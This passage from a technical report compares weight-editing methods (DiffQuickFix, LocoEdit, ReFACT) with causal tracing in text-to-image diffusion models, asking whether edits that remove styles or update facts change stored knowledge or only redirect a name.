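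Unlike the GPT-J result, this result meets both predictions of the storage argument. But it also follows from the simpler explanation of the trace, that the first attention layer matters because the word enters the encoder there. An edit in a later block can't remove the copies of "Van Gogh" that other tokens have already picked up. An edit in the first block comes early enough to avoid this problem, and it also spreads to later tokens that attend strongly to the name, because their keys overlap with the edited one.

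The comparison between layers is also limited because DiffQuickFix gives each layer only the output that the same layer would produce for the replacement words. ROME searched for the most effective value at every layer in GPT-J, which may be why its edits worked almost everywhere. A similar search might make some of layers 1 to 11 in the text encoder editable too.

The test also covered only attention layers, not the encoder's 12 MLPs. Arad, Orgad and Belinkov (2023) introduced *ReFACT*, a method that edits one MLP layer in the same kind of encoder. For the prompt "The President of the United States", it looks for a value that brings the encoder's vector at the end-of-text token close to the one for "Joe Biden" and keeps it far from those for a set of contrasting examples. They developed this objective because the direct optimization they tried first didn't work well in CLIP. Any successful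 edit of this kind counts against the idea that an association can be changed only in the first attention layer, even though restoring a single MLP never brought the content back in the trace.

The match between tracing and editing is weaker still in Stable Diffusion 2.1, where a clear peak in the trace didn't guarantee a successful edit. Its larger encoder has the same single causal state, and the first edits there removed styles and objects. But Basu, Rezaei and colleagues later found that DiffQuickFix sometimes failed in this model, mainly when updating facts.

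### Cross-attention: editable without being causal in the trace

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues edited the denoising network instead. Their method, LocoEdit, changes the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers that LocoGen had selected by giving layers a different caption. (These keys and values are part of attention and differ from those of the memory view.) For each matrix, the input is the text encoder's vector at the last token of the subject. LocoEdit uses the formula above, with λ = 0.01, to make the matrix's output for "Van Gogh" match its original output for "a painting".

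LocoEdit worked in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, OpenJourney and SD-XL. The edits lowered the CLIPScore for styles and objects and raised it for corrected facts. The drop for styles was largest in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and OpenJourney. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, LocoEdit performed about as well as DiffQuickFix on styles, better on facts and slightly worse on objects. With objects, it often changed distinctive features without replacing the whole object.

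To measure side effects, the researchers generated images for 320 ordinary prompts, each placing an everyday object in one of four locations, before and after the edits. The table gives the average CLIPScore, multiplied by 100:

| Editing method | After a style edit | After an object edit |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 30.04 | 30.04 |
| DiffQuickFix | 29.61 | 29.32 |
| LocoEdit | 29.99 | 29.40 |

Both methods did little harm, and LocoEdit did slightly less.

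The results of these edits conflict with the causal trace. In Stable Diffusion, restoring a cross-attention layer generally did not bring back a style, but editing two of these layers removed it. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues did not edit the layers that did restore content, such as the residual layers, because they considered the nonlinear parts of those layers unsuitable for an exact formula. Weight editing has therefore not tested whether those layers store visual knowledge, as the trace suggests.

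LocoEdit's success at the layers LocoGen identifies adds little independent evidence about storage, because the two interventions are almost the same. LocoEdit writes the effect of LocoGen's replacement caption into the weights, so if LocoGen works and one token carries most of the artist's name, LocoEdit should work too. LocoEdit is still useful for making a permanent change.

The researchers also compared editing the selected layers with editing every cross-attention layer. In their examples for objects and facts, editing every layer sometimes produced the wrong picture. This is a reason to edit fewer layers, but a test of the location would compare the selected layers with a different window of the same size.

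In DeepFloyd, LocoGen found layers that controlled a style or a fact for each prompt, but edits to those layers produced images that didn't make sense. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues attribute this to the T5 encoder, in which tokens after the name also hold important information about it. Changing how the layers respond to the name's last token alone leaves this information in place, while changing how they respond to every token could destroy much of the prompt's other information.

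If they are right, DeepFloyd's failed edits reflect how the text encoder spreads information and aren't evidence against the layers LocoGen identified. Edits can therefore mislead, since they can succeed in layers that didn't store the association and fail in layers that control it.

### Changing knowledge or redirecting a name

When DiffQuickFix replaces "Eiffel Tower" with "Taj Mahal", the model draws the Taj Mahal for prompts that name the Eiffel Tower. But Basu, Zhao and colleagues found that the Eiffel Tower still appeared in pictures of Paris. The edit had only changed which building the model draws when a prompt names the tower, and the model retained the tower's appearance and its association with Paris.

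Removing Van Gogh's style left a similar exception. The prompt "Starry Night painting", which names one of his works but not him, could still produce the style. The edit did work for misspellings and for descriptions such as "Dutch artist with one ear". The result for descriptions is informative only if the unedited model produced Van Gogh's style from them, since otherwise the edit had nothing to block.

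Basu, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their edits don't remove concepts from the UNet. They expect that a carefully optimized prompt could still produce a style the edit was meant to remove. They also expect that someone with access to the weights could restore Van Gogh's style, for example, by fine-tuning only the text encoder on his paintings. This would be possible because the UNet can still generate images in his style.

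LocoEdit acts inside the denoising network, so it comes closer to the visual knowledge, but it also works by making the network respond to one name as it would to another. DiffQuickFix edits the text encoder's first layer and LocoEdit edits the cross-attention matrices, yet each can remove Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5. If either location held the description of his brushstrokes, one of the methods removed the style without changing that description. The simplest explanation is that each method interrupts the route from the name to the picture.

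The 2025 unlearning experiment by Zarei and colleagues has the same ambiguity. The style disappeared from prompts that named the artist, as we would expect if the model had either lost the ability to produce the style or begun to associate the artist's name with something else. Testing prompts that call for the style without naming the artist, such as the titles of famous works, would help distinguish these explanations.

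The distinction is less sharp for facts such as who the British monarch is. This fact links a description to a person, so an edit to the text encoder that redirects "the British monarch" from Queen Elizabeth to Prince Charles can correct the model's output by updating the fact itself. The information about what Charles looks like can stay where it was.

Even so, a corrected answer doesn't show that the old link was in the edited matrix. Basu, Zhao and colleagues updated five facts, and for two of them the unedited model seems to have had no definite answer to replace. It drew a mixture of politicians for the vice president of the United States and a random English cricketer for the captain of the England Test cricket team. In these two cases, the edit probably created a link that had not been stored anywhere.
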